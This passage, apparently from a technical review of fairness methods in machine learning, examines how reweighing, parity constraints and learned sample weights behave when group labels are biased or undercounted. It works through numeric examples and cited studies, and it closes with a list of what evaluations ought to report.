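| 80% | 10% | 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

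The two middle rows have similar shifts, but the harm differs because the group in the third row had more true cases near the decision threshold.

The formula is exact only for an unpenalised logistic regression that includes group membership, fits the true pattern and has plenty of data. In the simulations, the other features gave no information about group. Clinics often leave race out of their models, so group differences enter through related features and the effect may differ. The team did not test this on real data, although they cite a 2024 study by Wong and colleagues in which reweighing was associated with underestimated risk for some groups.

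### When the records undercount a group

The same shift can correct an error if a group's cases are missing from the records. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Mothers from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for it, so its recorded prevalence among them may be too low.

Suppose a minority's true prevalence is 13.5% but its recorded prevalence is 7%, while the majority's is correctly recorded as 10%. The weights then raise the minority's log-odds by 0.32, which is in the right direction but less than half the full correction of 0.73. With complete records, the weights would have lowered the minority's log-odds by 0.26. The clinic cannot tell from the recorded labels alone whether its records are complete.

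The hiring file illustrates the argument of Wick and colleagues that biased test labels create a false conflict between fairness and accuracy. Because 20 of group B's suitable applicants have the wrong label, two rules rank differently depending on the labels:

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept suitable applicants in group A, reject all of group B | 90% | 70% |
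| Accept suitable applicants in both groups | 80% | 100% |

Wick and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data and on COMPAS. They treated the COMPAS labels as true and added bias to a copy. Their methods included Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and two penalties on the difference between the groups' average predictions, one using the training data and the other using extra unlabelled data. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than ordinarily trained models when judged on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

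Their main experiments assume that the groups truly have equal shares of positives, and the team selected COMPAS test data to meet this assumption. Without that selection, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even on the true labels when label bias was low, and improved it only once the bias was large enough.

The team also tried removing some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples from the training data. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The penalty on unlabelled data did not overcorrect, because those data still had the right mix of people.

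*ABCFair* (2024) supports the argument with a dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels about school performance. It trained models on the biased labels and tested them on both sets. Fairness and accuracy rose together on the unbiased labels, and the methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is always some ideal distribution on which a model can be as fair and as accurate as possible, but it does not show that the real population follows that distribution.

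### Parity constraints and uneven label errors

Requiring equal rates can also do harm when the labels are wrong. Wang, Liu and Levy examine the case where one group's labels are accurate and the other's have errors in both directions. Suppose each group has 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable people, and 30% of group B's labels are flipped. Group B's 100 recorded positives then consist of 70 suitable people and 30 unsuitable ones.

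A model that accepts 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in each group treats the groups alike. But 30% of group B's recorded positives are unsuitable, so the model accepts 90% of group A's recorded positives and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of group B's, an apparent gap of 24 points. If the model uses one rule for both groups, it can close that gap only by accepting suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

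Wang, Liu and Levy saw a similar effect on Adult. They flipped 30% of the women's training labels, left the men's alone and required equal true positive rates:

| | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

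The true positive gap fell from 4.7 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell for both groups. It fell more for the men, although their labels were correct.

They also give a formula for the gap that remains hidden when a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels:

true positive gap = |recorded true positive rate − recorded false positive rate| × |difference in the groups' error rates|

The error rate here is the share of truly positive people with a negative recorded label. With recorded rates of 80% and 20% and error rates of 0% and 30%, the hidden gap would be 18 points. The formula assumes that once a person's recorded label is known, their true label doesn't affect the prediction. This assumption is false for group B's 30 suitable applicants in the hiring file, who get the same prediction whichever label the recruiters recorded.

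Blum and Stangl could prove that an equal opportunity constraint repairs biased labels because their model of label bias allows errors in only one direction. Every recorded positive is truly positive, so the true positive rate measured on them is still right. Errors in the other direction would put unsuitable people among the recorded positives and distort the rate.

### How far this applies to learned weights

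Kamiran and Calders's formula makes group and label independent in the weighted data, but the weights in BADS need not do so. By Jiang and Nachum's condition, weighted training recovers the true labels only if the weights undo the bias at every combination of features. If the labels are already correct, positive and negative examples with the same features therefore need the same average weight. The formula breaks this condition whenever prevalence differs between groups. Learned weights can satisfy it, so Ionescu and colleagues' numbers do not apply to them.

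But learned weights can shift errors in another way. With a loss threshold of 0.69, BADS would lower the weight of every example whose recorded label has a predicted probability below 50%. Among true cases, these are the ones the model misses. In the simulation with the higher-prevalence minority, they make up about 41% of the majority's cases and 31% of the minority's. In the group with more missed cases, BADS would lower the weight of more of the examples that could help the model find such cases, unless the reference set corrected the model first.

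Fair-BADS can also reintroduce independence through its reference set, in which Zhang and colleagues assume that labels are unrelated to group. If a clinic built such a set when true prevalence was 13.5% in one group and 10% in the other, the set would make predictions for the two groups more similar, much as the formula does.

The alignment step could also cause losses, because it does not favor the group with the better models. Zhang and colleagues report overall accuracy and gaps but not each group's error rates. So even on LFW-A, where accuracy rose as the gap narrowed, the results do not show whether the better-served group lost true positives.

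### What a test should report

Ionescu and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rates alongside the gap, and checking group sizes and prevalence before reweighing. For a method that learns weights, a useful report would include:

- each group's false negative and false positive rates, with ordinary training and with the learned weights
- the number of people and true cases in each group, so that readers can turn rates into missed cases
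- how the team established that the test labels are sound, and for which groups
- the average weight of positive and negative examples in each group, which shows which way the weights push its predictions
- the same error rates for combinations such as race and sex, where the numbers allow
- how much all these figures change when the team repeats ordinary training with a different random seed.

Tomar's audit shows why the last item matters. For cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, Tomar checked whether a group defined by both race and sex became worse off. This happened in 55% of cases when the only change was to rerun ordinary training with another seed, compared with 30% for reweighing and 36% for another method that changes the training data. Without the rerun result, the 30% or 36% could look like evidence of hidden harm.

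Reliable labels are the hardest item to provide. Researchers who add bias to clean data still have the original labels, but a company would need something like the open trial period to get them. *How to be fair?* points out that even the demographic parity gap, which needs no labels, can be wrong if the test data contain the wrong mix of people.

The test set also has to be large. Each test set in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations had about 81 true cases in the higher-prevalence minority, so a rise of 6.1 points meant about five more missed cases. Running 3,000 repetitions let them measure that rise precisely. A clinic with one test set of that size could easily mistake the same harm for chance.
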